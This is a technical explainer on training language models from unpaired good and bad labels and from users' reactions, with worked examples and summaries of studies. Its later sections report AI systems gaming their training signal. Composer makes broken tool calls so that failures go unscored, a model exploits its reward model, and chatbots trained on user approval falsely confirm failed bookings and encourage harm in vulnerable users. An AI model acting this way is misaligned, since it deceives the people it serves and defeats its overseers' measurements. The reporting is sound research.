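$$w\,E_+[\log p_\theta]-(1-w)\,E_-[\log p_\theta]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

If κ equals (1 − w)/(1 − t), the ideal solution is p+ for any w, and w affects only the noise in the estimate. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tune w and κ separately, and usually set both to 0.5 when they use both piles. When t is 0.5, this κ is half the value that gives p+, and any response with an approval probability below 0.25 has a negative coefficient. The objective then keeps pushing that response's probability toward zero. In the running example, this eliminates C and leads to about (0.95, 0.05, 0).

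Computing the KL term requires more than the probabilities of the marked responses. For language models, PMPO computes the divergence at each position between the full next-token distributions of the reference model and the model being trained, then adds up the results. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation because developers who can't calculate the term exactly need many samples from the reference model.

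### PMPO's experiments

The first tests of PMPO used a deliberately simple task, finding the minimum of standard mathematical functions. The program drew four points at a time and marked the better two as good and the other two as bad. PMPO succeeded whether it used only the good points, only the bad points, or both.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues then trained simulated robots to stand, walk and handle objects, using a learned value function to mark the best two of every four actions as good. PMPO matched or beat the older method it extends. Learning from bad actions alone worked only with κ above 1, and training could quickly collapse without a KL term. Learning from good actions alone was insensitive to κ. When PMPO learned from both good and bad actions, the best results generally needed κ above 0.5. These results fit the algebra, because marking two of four actions as good fixes t at one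 half, where the exact weights are 2 for bad actions alone and 1 for an even mix of good and bad.

In one experiment, a robot-stacking task had to be learned from a fixed dataset of 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad. The first 40,000 supplied the examples of good and bad actions. Imitating all the attempts gave an average reward of 24, and adding extra weight on the good actions raised this only to 26. Imitation with a penalty on the bad actions gave 77, and combining all three gave 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues chose the data to make this effect strong, so the results are a favourable case for learning from bad examples.

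They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each, and a reward model's scores determined which two were good and which two were bad. Training on both the good and bad responses was faster than training on either set alone, and the result was competitive with DPO. GPT-4 usually preferred the PMPO-trained model's responses to the original model's, but the win rate dropped partway through training even though the reward model's scores had been improving. The model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and the version trained on both sets did so soonest.

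In this experiment, as in all the others except robot stacking, the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. The final models had therefore been through repeated rounds. As the target sharpens over these rounds, it places more weight on any errors in the marks.

### KTO on diffusion language models

KTO remains a common starting point for new methods. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on its loss to train models that write programs, and *ToolRec* (2026) uses a weighted version to learn which suggestions phone users will click.

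Diffusion language models are a harder case. They start from a fully masked response and fill in the tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right, so the probability of a finished response is no longer a simple product of token probabilities, and computing it exactly is impractical. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a lower bound on the log probability, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its method, ELBO-KTO, estimates this bound by masking random parts of a response several times and measuring how well the model predicts the missing tokens. The difference between the trained model's bound and the reference model's bound replaces log ρ.

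This difference is not itself a bound, because subtracting the two estimates can leave an error of either sign. It is also noisy, but masking the same tokens for both models cancels much of the noise.

ELBO-KTO also replaces KTO's z₀ with the average estimated log ratio in the batch, which can be negative. This average is similar to BCO's offset and requires no extra computation. In three pairs of runs, using it raised the win rate by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with using no reference point. Jindal and colleagues did not compare it with the original z₀, so it is unclear whether allowing negative values helped.

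They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o mini compare its responses with those of the original model. Counting each tie as half a win, the trained model won 65.9% of comparisons on MIX-14K and 62.3% on a version of UltraFeedback. The good responses in the two test sets beat the original model 70.1% and 61.6% of the time. A second judge gave similar results. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, while scores on other tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point.

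Jindal and colleagues also removed part of the data from each set, adjusting the weights to keep the sets balanced. Removing good examples did much more harm than removing bad ones. This agrees with the preference for good examples in the original KTO experiments.

### When a sharper target helps

The table gives the ideal solutions for the running example, where the two piles are the same size. None of these settings is inherently correct, and a short training run would not reach any of the solutions.

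| Method | A | B | C | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFT (unclipped), RDRO, PMPO with exact κ | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 69.5% |
| BCO, free offset, β = 2 | 0.805 | 0.158 | 0.037 | 69% |
| BCO, free offset, β = 1 | 0.935 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 77% |
| PMPO, w = κ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 77% |
| BCO, free offset, β = 0.1 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 80% |
| KTO, equal weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

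Whether it is good to go beyond p+ depends on why the labeller sometimes rejects A. For example, a reference model might answer a factual question correctly 60% of the time, and labellers might mislabel one response in five. The preferred distribution would then be correct 86% of the time, and wrong the other 14% only because labellers marked some wrong answers as good. BCO with β = 1 would be correct 96% of the time, and KTO 100%. A method that is consistent for p+ would preserve the effect of the labelling errors, however much data the developer collected.

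In the earlier coffee example, 55% of people like iced coffee and 45% like hot. Matching p+ would serve the drinks in those proportions. BCO with β = 0.1 would serve iced coffee 98% of the time, and KTO would always serve it. The marks would be the same if everyone wanted iced coffee and 45% of the marks were mistakes. Choosing a target therefore requires an assumption about why people disagree, and we can't test that assumption with unpaired data that doesn't identify the labellers.

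A sharper target also helps when good responses are rare. For example, when the reference model wrote C 95% of the time, matching p+ raised approval only to 25%. BCO with β = 1 would lead to (0.56, 0.09, 0.35) and 49% approval, and KTO with equal weights would make the model always answer A. Matching p+ and then sampling at a lower temperature, which favours a model's most probable outputs, would not have the same effect, because C is still the most probable response under p+.

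Takahashi and colleagues criticise KTO because it relies on a model of human preferences that may be wrong, so it isn't guaranteed to converge to p+. This is accurate but not enough to rank the methods, since KTO and BCO also have definite targets.

A better objection is that a developer can change these targets without meaning to. Under KTO, discarding some of the good examples moves the cut-off unless the weights compensate, and under BCO a tenfold change in β can turn a model that gives varied answers into one that gives a single answer. RDRO has a similar weakness if the developer sets t wrongly. The advantage of p+ is that the marks and the reference model define it before anyone chooses a loss, so a developer can distinguish intended departures from accidental ones.

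## When the data do not fit the mixture

The marks and the reference model define a preferred distribution only if the reference model wrote the responses and the labeller marked all of them. DDRO and RDRO also need one value of t, the approval share, that fits every prompt. These conditions can fail even when the labels are honest. Some prompts are harder than others, so t may differ between them. Another model may have written the responses, the developer may not know t, and sometimes nobody has recorded any bad responses.

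### Easy and hard prompts

Suppose half the prompts are easy, with an approval share of 0.9, and half are hard, with a share of 0.1. The overall share is 0.5. Out of 1,000 responses, the labeller approves 450 answers to easy prompts and 50 answers to hard ones. So nine-tenths of the good examples are answers to easy prompts, and nine-tenths of the bad examples are answers to hard ones.

A method that compares all the good responses with all the bad ones, regardless of prompt, will confound the difficulty of a prompt with the quality of a response. Suppose a response is equally common among the good and the bad responses to its own prompt, so its density ratio g\* is 1. In the pooled data, its ratio is 1/9 if the prompt is easy and 9 if it is hard. With t = 0.5, DDRO converts these into target likelihood ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, although the correct value is 1 in both cases. RDRO has the same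 two targets, because pooling replaces r\* = a/t(x) with a/0.5.

No model can meet these targets, because its probabilities for each prompt must sum to one. The targets add up to 1.8 on the easy prompt and 0.2 on the hard prompt, so the model must give the remaining 0.8 on the hard prompt to other responses. RDRO's loss rises least if that probability goes to responses the reference model almost never writes, because they hardly appear in either pile. At the exact minimum, a model trained with RDRO would answer most hard prompts with these strange responses.

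Short training runs do not get that far, which may be why RDRO's scores barely changed with t. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the approval share can vary between prompts in both of their datasets. They add that their error bound stays finite for any t between 0 and 1. But the proof assumes the mixture relation, so if t is wrong, the bound no longer limits the distance to p+.

### Reweighting by prompt

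Jung and colleagues designed part of BCO for this problem. Their example is a deployed chatbot that writes well but codes badly, so most of its good ratings come from writing prompts and most of its bad ratings from coding prompts. They found a similar pattern in UltraFeedback when they counted only GPT-3.5's most helpful answers as good. Conversational tasks had roughly as many good answers as bad ones, while question-answering tasks had far fewer good ones.

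Their remedy is a small classifier that reads only the prompt and predicts which pile it came from. BCO then multiplies the loss on each bad example by

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{good pile}\,|\,x)}{\Pr(\text{bad pile}\,|\,x)}$$

In the example, this weight is 9 for the easy prompts and 1/9 for the hard ones. After weighting, nine-tenths of the responses in each pile are to easy prompts, so any remaining difference between the piles comes from the responses. The correction assumes that the piles differ only in their mix of prompts.

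But reweighting the bad examples can let a few of them dominate the estimate, because a bad answer to an easy prompt now counts 81 times as much as a bad answer to a hard one. The hard prompts, where the model most needs to improve, also supply only a tenth of the training signal. A developer could instead reweight the good examples, so that both sets would consist mostly of examples from hard prompts. Jung and colleagues tried this on three datasets, and it gave the best results on one but did worse than no reweighting on another.

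They also built a dataset with a severe mismatch, taking good examples mainly from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and bad ones mainly from FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both a good and a bad response, KTO and unweighted BCO made the model worse than its starting point on FLAN tasks, while weighted BCO still improved it. Without the weights, a model can apparently lower its loss by avoiding anything that looks like an answer to a FLAN task, whether good or bad.

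Noise in the weights matters too. In the test where reweighting raised BCO's win rate from 13.8% to 16.2%, the weights came from averaging eight classifiers. A single classifier raised the win rate only to 14.6%.

It is less clear that the correction works for the reason given. Jung and colleagues also tried weighting examples by the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which gives more weight to prompts that could have come from either pile. This variant beat both KTO and unweighted BCO. But entropy is the same for a prediction of 0.9 as for one of 0.1, so this weighting would correct nothing in the example above. Part of the benefit may come from ignoring prompts that appear in only one pile.

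### A separate approval share for each prompt

Reweighting is enough for BCO, which does not use t(x), the approval share of each prompt. DDRO and RDRO need t(x) to turn a density ratio into a probability. NFT measures t(x) directly, which is practical only when marks take almost no effort to collect. For other data, Takahashi and colleagues propose training a lightweight model to predict t(x) from the prompt.

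The classifier in BCO is already such a model, provided the collector kept every marked response. In that case the probability that a prompt comes from the good pile is its approval share. To use this estimate in RDRO, a developer would also have to change the loss. With T = log ρ as before, the losses become

$$(1+t(x))\,\text{softplus}(T)-T\ \text{ on good examples},\qquad t(x)\,\text{softplus}(T)\ \text{ on bad examples}$$

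and the developer takes a plain average over all the examples, without averaging each pile separately. For each prompt, the expected loss is then t(x) times the correct RDRO loss, so its minimum is at p+ for easy and hard prompts alike. Takahashi and colleagues leave the idea to future work, so there is no evidence yet that a small model can predict approval shares well enough to help.

### Responses that another model wrote

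Higuchi and Suzuki trained their Pythia and LLaMA models on responses written by other models. If the model that wrote a 200-token response gave each token 1.05 times the probability that the reference model does, it would give the whole response about 17,000 times the probability. The mixture relation limits this ratio to 1/t for good responses, which is only 2.56 at t = 0.39, so good responses from another model will often exceed the limit.

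Suppose the two piles in the running example stay the same, with p+ = (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) and t = 0.5, but we train a different reference model that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ceiling for A is now 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, half of A's probability under p+. If the trained model did match p+, its implied unpreferred distribution would give A a probability of −0.4. The table shows what the losses produce instead, using DDRO's original loss without the wrapper.

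| Distribution | A | B | C | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 27.5% |
| Minimum of DDRO's loss | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 37% |
| Minimum of RDRO's loss | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 46% |
| New reference model's own preferred distribution | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 57% |
| Preferred distribution in the data | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 69.5% |

Neither method reaches the preferred distribution in the data, or even the one the same labeller would have produced by marking the new reference model's responses. DDRO does worse because its barrier at ρ = 2 stops the probability of A from rising above 0.4, and the model trained with it still answers C most often. More data would not help. BCO does not use the mixture relation, and with β = 1 and a free offset it would give about (0.84, 0.13, 0.03).

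A simple fix is to run supervised fine-tuning on the good and bad examples together, ignoring their labels, before preference training. The developer can then use the result as the reference model. This fine-tuning moves the model toward f·p+ + (1 − f)·p-, where f is the fraction of good examples in the dataset, so the new reference model satisfies the mixture relation with t = f. In the example, it would produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and preference training could again learn p+.

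This would also justify setting t to the dataset's good fraction, as Takahashi and colleagues do. That choice works even if the collector has randomly discarded three quarters of the good examples, because the reference model learns the mixture that remains. If the share of approved responses differed between prompts, f would have to vary with the prompt.

The drawback is that the model first has to learn to write bad responses. If it is stronger than the models that wrote the data, it may lose abilities that the second stage does not restore. The developer should also use separate examples for the two stages, since a reference model that has memorised particular responses will give them far too much probability.

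Practitioners usually fine-tune the model on the good responses alone first, as Jung and colleagues did. This suits BCO but not the mixture relation. When the reference model equals p+, the relation can hold only if the good and bad responses have the same distribution.

### Estimating an unknown approval share

If the fraction of good responses in a dataset is unreliable, as it is after splitting pairs, a developer can estimate t from new labels or by comparing averages across the good and bad sets. Neither is possible when the developer has only good responses and can no longer consult the labeller.

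Estimating t from samples of p+ and the mixture p_ref, without knowing anything about p-, is called mixture proportion estimation. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* why the data alone cannot determine t. If some value of t fits, every smaller value fits too, because one can always reassign some of the good responses to the unknown bad distribution.

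In the running example, p_ref is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p+ is (0.80, 0.18, 0.02). Each value of t implies a bad distribution, (p_ref − t p+)/(1 − t):

| Assumed t | Implied share of A | Implied share of B | Implied share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.33 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The first three rows are all possible. Only values above 0.625 are impossible, because they would make A's share negative. This limit is the smallest p_ref/p+ over the responses. That ratio equals t/a, so the limit is the true t divided by the labeller's highest approval probability, or 0.5/0.8 here.

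So the largest possible value is the true one only if some response is always approved. The general condition is irreducibility, which *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines as the bad distribution not being a mixture that contains the good one. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that a slightly stronger condition holds exactly when some examples are certainly positive. The two distributions may still overlap everywhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the case of two bell curves with different centres, where irreducibility holds if the positive curve is at least as wide as the other. Nearly every example far enough out on one side is then positive.

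A program that marks answers right or wrong satisfies the condition, but we can also use it to measure t directly. Human labellers who sometimes reject even the best response do not satisfy it. In that case, an estimator that converges to the largest possible t will overestimate the approval share, however much data it gets. If a labeller tossed a coin for every mark, the estimate would be 1 instead of one half.

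Whole responses rarely repeat, so we can't compute p_ref/p+ by counting. Garg and colleagues' method, Best Bin Estimation, trains a classifier to tell good examples from unlabelled ones. It then takes the highest-scoring examples, the top bin, and divides the fraction of unlabelled examples that fall in it by the fraction of good examples that do. If the top bin contains no bad examples, this ratio is t. A smaller bin is usually purer but gives a noisier ratio, so the method uses the cut-off that minimises an upper confidence limit on the ratio.

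In the running example, the best bin contains only A. Half of the reference model's responses and 80% of the good ones are As, so the estimate of t is again 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Garg and colleagues bound this bias by (1 − t) times the fraction of bad examples that fall in the bin divided by the fraction of good ones that do. Here the bound is 0.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.125, which equals the actual error. Noise can be a bigger problem than bias. With 1,000 examples of each kind and a top bin that contains only 5% of the good ones, their 90% confidence bound on the error exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out any value of t.

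### Learning from good marks alone

Developers often have examples of what they want but none of what they don't want. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier from positive examples and a second, unlabelled set that mixes positives and negatives. For a language model, responses drawn from the reference model form such a mixture, with t as the share of positives, and the developer can generate as many as needed.

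To see how a classifier can learn from this, let ℓ₊ be its loss on an example when the right label is good and ℓ₋ its loss when the right label is bad. With full labels, its expected loss would be

$$t\,E_+[\ell_+]+(1-t)\,E_-[\ell_-]$$

The second term needs bad examples, but rearranging the mixture relation gives it without them:

$$(1-t)\,E_-[\ell_-]=E_{\text{ref}}[\ell_-]-t\,E_+[\ell_-]$$

The classifier treats every unlabelled response as bad and then subtracts the loss that the good ones among them must have contributed. For example, suppose it labels A good and B and C bad, with a loss of 1 for each mistake. Treating all of the reference model's responses as bad gives an average loss of 0.5, because half of them are As. The good As account for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of this. The remaining 0.1 is the true share of responses that are bad As.

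The subtraction works on average but fails when a flexible model memorises its data. The model can assign a probability near one to every labelled example being good and every unlabelled one being bad. The first average on the right then goes to zero, while the loss from calling the labelled examples bad grows without limit, so the difference falls toward minus infinity. Because the true quantity cannot be negative, Kiryo and colleagues (2017) replace a negative difference with zero.

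Unlike the identity, RDRO's loss does not need t or the mixture relation if it compares the good responses with fresh responses from the reference model. With the mismatched reference model above, the best ratios would be 4, 0.6 and 0.04, which give exactly (0.80, 0.18, 0.02). However, the fresh responses are unlabelled and come from a distribution the developer already has, so they contain no information about what the labeller prefers. All of that information is in the good responses, as it is in supervised fine-tuning, which has the same target. The classifier's advantage is that it raises the probability of a good response less strongly once that probability has already risen.

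Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to images in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*. They built a classifier from the likelihood ratio between a trained model and a reference model, using real images as the positives and the reference model's own images as the second set. This improved a strong diffusion model's Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, from 1.79 to 1.30 on small images and from 1.96 to 1.26 on large ones. Each round of training took less than 1% as many passes through the data as the original training. But the model had originally learned from real images too, so the gain came from using the data better rather than from new information.

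### C-BPO: other people's writing as the unlabelled set

The unlabelled set is more informative when it comes from people. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (May 2026) uses PU learning to make a model write like a particular user. The user's past texts are the good examples, and texts by other users on similar tasks are the unlabelled set. There are no bad examples.

The obvious approach is to mark all of those as bad and run KTO or BCO. The trouble is that other people's texts are mostly fine. They use correct grammar, stick to the subject and follow the conventions of a film review or a scientific abstract, and a model that learns to avoid them also learns to avoid those qualities. C-BPO, the method in the paper, therefore treats the other users' texts as unlabelled. It keeps BCO's losses ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ and applies the identity and its non-negative correction:

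$$E_{\text{user}}[\ell_+]+\frac{1}{1-t}\max\{0,\ E_{\text{others}}[\ell_-]-t\,E_{\text{user}}[\ell_-]\}$$

Here t is the share of other users' writing that would also suit the target user. The mixture is only an analogy, since the target user wrote none of those texts. According to the paper, users share general features, such as knowledge of the task, and the subtraction cancels the penalty on those features.

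The experiments tested Mistral 7B on five writing tasks and compared its output with what the users had written. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. CoPE is a rival method that generates its own bad examples for each user and trains with DPO.

| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
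|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's texts only | 0.218 | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.182 | 0.454 |
| KTO, others marked bad | 0.229 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.173 | 0.431 |
| BCO, others marked bad | 0.231 | 0.132 | 0.112 | 0.179 | 0.443 |
| CoPE | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.461 |
| C-BPO | 0.269 | 0.154 | 0.118 | 0.198 | 0.481 |

Marking other users' texts as bad improved results on abstracts, but on the other four tasks it made no difference or made results worse. C-BPO beat KTO and BCO on every task, and CoPE on all but the Reddit posts. Most of the gains are only 0.01 to 0.04, and word overlap only indirectly measures whether someone would recognise the text as their own.

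Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, KTO and BCO got worse when the other users were chosen to resemble the target user. C-BPO worked best with a higher t for these similar users, and with a lower t for users chosen to be as different as possible. In the second, training on a group of similar users sharply reduced the probability of the other users' texts under BCO, but reduced it much less under C-BPO. More data from other users did not always help. When the target user had written little, using 1.5 times as many texts by others as by the target user gave worse results than using equal numbers.

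The weak point is the estimate of t. The researchers train a classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's, then divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on the user's. With equal numbers of each, this gives the right answer if the good and bad texts do not overlap. In the running example they do overlap, and a perfect classifier would give an estimate of 0.78, although the true value is 0.5 and no value above 0.625 is possible. But when the researchers varied t directly, the best value was close to the estimate, so the estimate may serve well enough as a starting point for tuning. C-BPO also needs access to the raw writing of many users, which privacy rules may forbid.

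### Missing findings, teachers and guessed labels

In medicine, the unlabelled examples can be findings that a report doesn't mention. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed X-rays from a public dataset. In 14 of the 32 cases where at least one of them saw an enlarged heart, the original report didn't mention it. A model trained on such reports learns to leave out the finding too.

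PU-DPO edits a draft report into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that doesn't. If the original report mentions the finding, the version that mentions it is better. If not, the case counts as unlabelled, and the PU identity corrects DPO's loss. In one test, the researchers deleted up to 30% of the mentions at random. The model's sensitivity, the share of real findings it reports, stayed at about 0.76 with PU-DPO but fell steadily with uncorrected DPO. They gave PU-DPO the true share of positives in that test, but with real reports they estimated it, partly by Best Bin Estimation.

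With the real reports, the correction did not help for enlarged hearts, the condition that reports omitted most often. This appears to be because this kind of PU learning usually assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of all the positives. For enlarged hearts, a statistical test found that the mentioned and unmentioned cases differed. Doctors may leave out mild cases, or not mention the heart when they ordered the X-ray to check a tube. The same assumption applies to good marks on a chatbot's responses. If only some kinds of good response get marked, the good examples do not represent p+, and no value of t can correct for this.

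*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the positive-unlabeled setting without the PU identity. A large model writes one answer to each prompt, which serves as the positive example. A small model then writes several answers, scores each by comparing it with the large model's answer, and trains toward the higher-scoring ones. This method beat both supervised fine-tuning and a version of GRPO on six tasks in writing, mathematics and image understanding. The PU identity corrects for hidden positives, but this method has no similar correction for errors that the small model fails to notice when it scores its own answers.

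*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a few labelled pairs and a large collection of unlabelled responses. The method scores the winners and losers in the pairs, finds the cut-off that would misclassify the fewest, and uses it to guess a label for every unlabelled response. Training relies on the pairs at first and gradually shifts toward the guessed labels. With 1% of UltraFeedback's pairs, a Mistral 7B model trained this way beat strong competing methods that had 10%. The method uses the share of good responses among the unlabelled ones to choose the cut-off, and the developer has to set that share in advance.

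## When the labels are users' reactions

When the labels are users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a copied answer or a typed thank-you, a method that learns the preferred distribution, p+, learns which responses get a good reaction. These may not be the good responses, because most users never react and those who do are not typical. Users may also approve of responses that harm them, which would be a problem even if everyone reacted.

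### Approval times the chance of reacting

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them as they end a conversation.

Let e(x,y) be the chance that a user who approves of a response shows it. The developer then records a good mark with probability a(x,y)·e(x,y), and the good pile follows the distribution

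$$\tilde p^+(y|x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,a(x,y)\,e(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,a(x,y')\,e(x,y')}$$

If e is the same for every response, it cancels. With e = 0.1, the good pile in the running example shrinks from 500 responses in 1,000 to 50, but it is still 80% A. The developer can also count silence as a bad mark, because the reference model is still a mixture of the two piles, now with t = 0.05. Given that value of t, RDRO would still target p+. KTO would need new weights, because equal weights would make it push down A along with B and C.

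Unequal reaction rates do more damage. Suppose A is a plain answer that people use and forget, while B and C are warm and chatty. Users who approve of A react 2% of the time, and those who approve of B or C react 20% of the time. The table shows what happens to 10,000 responses.

| Response | Written | Approved | Marked good | Share of good pile | True p+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80 | 29% | 80% |
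| B | 3,000 | 900 | 180 | 64% | 18% |
| C | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 7% | 2% |

A model that matched this good pile would get approval 42.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference model, so training on users' approval would make the same users approve less often. Collecting more reactions would not help, since these proportions are already exact.

Satisfied and dissatisfied users may also react at different rates. This is less serious if neither rate depends on the response, because it then changes the fraction of good examples but not the make-up of either set, just as discarding good examples at random would.

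Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, counting every message without one as a negative example, and used it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a Llama model. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, on about 0.128% of messages instead of 0.1%. It also used "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Training raised the share of goodbyes well above even their inflated share among messages with hearts, which was about 1.4%.

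A model can also learn to influence whether it gets a mark at all. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never counted against it. Cursor solved the problem by counting them as bad. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The mixture relation requires a mark on every response, and in both cases Composer had learned to give responses that didn't get one.

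### Correcting for silence

A developer who knew e could count each good mark 1/e times. In the table, each marked A would count 50 times and each marked B or C five times, which restores the 4,000, 900 and 100 approvals. The estimate would be noisy, because the developer would be inferring 4,000 approvals of A from 80 marks.

Usually e is unknown, and we can estimate only the product of a and e from the marks. Response A gets a good mark 1.6% of the time. This fits an approval probability of 0.8 and a reaction rate of 0.02, but it fits an approval probability of 0.02 and a reaction rate of 0.8 equally well. The positive-unlabelled methods in the previous section avoid this problem by assuming that every approved response is equally likely to get a mark.

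In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate both factors. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model, one to predict approval and the other to predict whether the user is disposed to act on an opinion. Together, the predictions give the probability that the user silently approved of an unmarked response. For an unmarked A, the correct probability is 0.8 × 0.98/0.984, or about 80%, so A counts as 0.8 of a good example and 0.2 of a bad one. The networks then learn from these fractional labels, and the cycle repeats.

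Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but estimating them correctly is the hardest part of the problem. If the two networks swapped their predictions, the probability of every observed mark would stay the same, so the marks alone cannot determine which network is predicting approval. That has to depend on something else, such as how the networks are initialized.

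The experiments simulated users' reactions by hiding some of the good labels in three datasets with known ratings. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model predicts.

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Positive-unlabelled, non-negative correction | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
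| ImplicitRM, reaction network frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On the first two datasets, most of the improvement came from no longer treating silence as disapproval, a change the older correction also makes. ImplicitRM's reward model was also more useful for training. A 7B Qwen model trained with it scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 0.84 when silence counted as bad.

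I would be cautious about applying these numbers to a real chatbot. In the simulation, the chance of reacting depended on the true preference, but in the paper's motivating example it depends on the kind of response, since people copy factual answers and rarely copy casual conversation. The lowest reaction rate in the tests was 10% of approved responses, far above the rate for Meta's hearts. ImplicitRM also assumes that a user who copies a response approves of it.

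### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Users also react in words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public conversation collections, WildChat and LMSYS. In the 109 hand-labelled conversations, complaints and rephrased requests were common in later turns, but praise was rare. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the chatbot break its safety rules, and the users were encouraging it to go on.

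Liu and colleagues then trained two 7B models, Mistral and Vicuna, with KTO, using praised responses as good examples and criticised ones as bad. On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, Mistral improved from 3.1 to 3.9 with the LMSYS data and to 5.1 with WildChat, while Vicuna barely changed. On the harder WildBench, Vicuna fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one dataset and to 24.3 with the other. Some of the noise came from the language model used to find reactions in the logs. In the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback.

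Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is hard to use. They had models revise criticised responses from 1,000 real conversations, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. For the large model, when only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that revision just 34% of the time, which could explain why earlier studies saw little benefit. The figures for real conversations are uncertain, because another model decided which problems were fixed and agreed only weakly with human checkers.

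The benefit came from the content of the complaints, which a good or bad mark doesn't record. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 48% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has, in effect, given a bad mark to a recipe that would suit most people.

### When users approve of what harms them

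*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of repeatedly training a chatbot on its users' approval. The researchers started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's responses from 1 to 10. The researchers used the top sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, then trained the chatbot on both with KTO. The updated chatbot wrote the responses for the next round.

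Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when users wanted support for them. As a booking assistant whose tool always failed, it told users their bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It learned to leave out the risks when users were considering something harmful, and to agree with users' political opinions, even extreme ones. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

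In another experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent, but the chatbot could learn to identify them without such descriptions. When half the users were vulnerable and the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, it learned to use the colour preference.

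A small minority is enough because p+ is defined separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes any information the model has about the user. The other 98% of users therefore do not dilute the minority's preferred distribution. Suppose the reference model encourages a harmful habit in 1% of its responses, and a vulnerable user approves of encouragement with probability 0.9 and of sound advice with probability 0.1. Exact matching raises the share of encouragement for such users to 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. For users with the opposite tastes, the share falls to 0.1% after one round.

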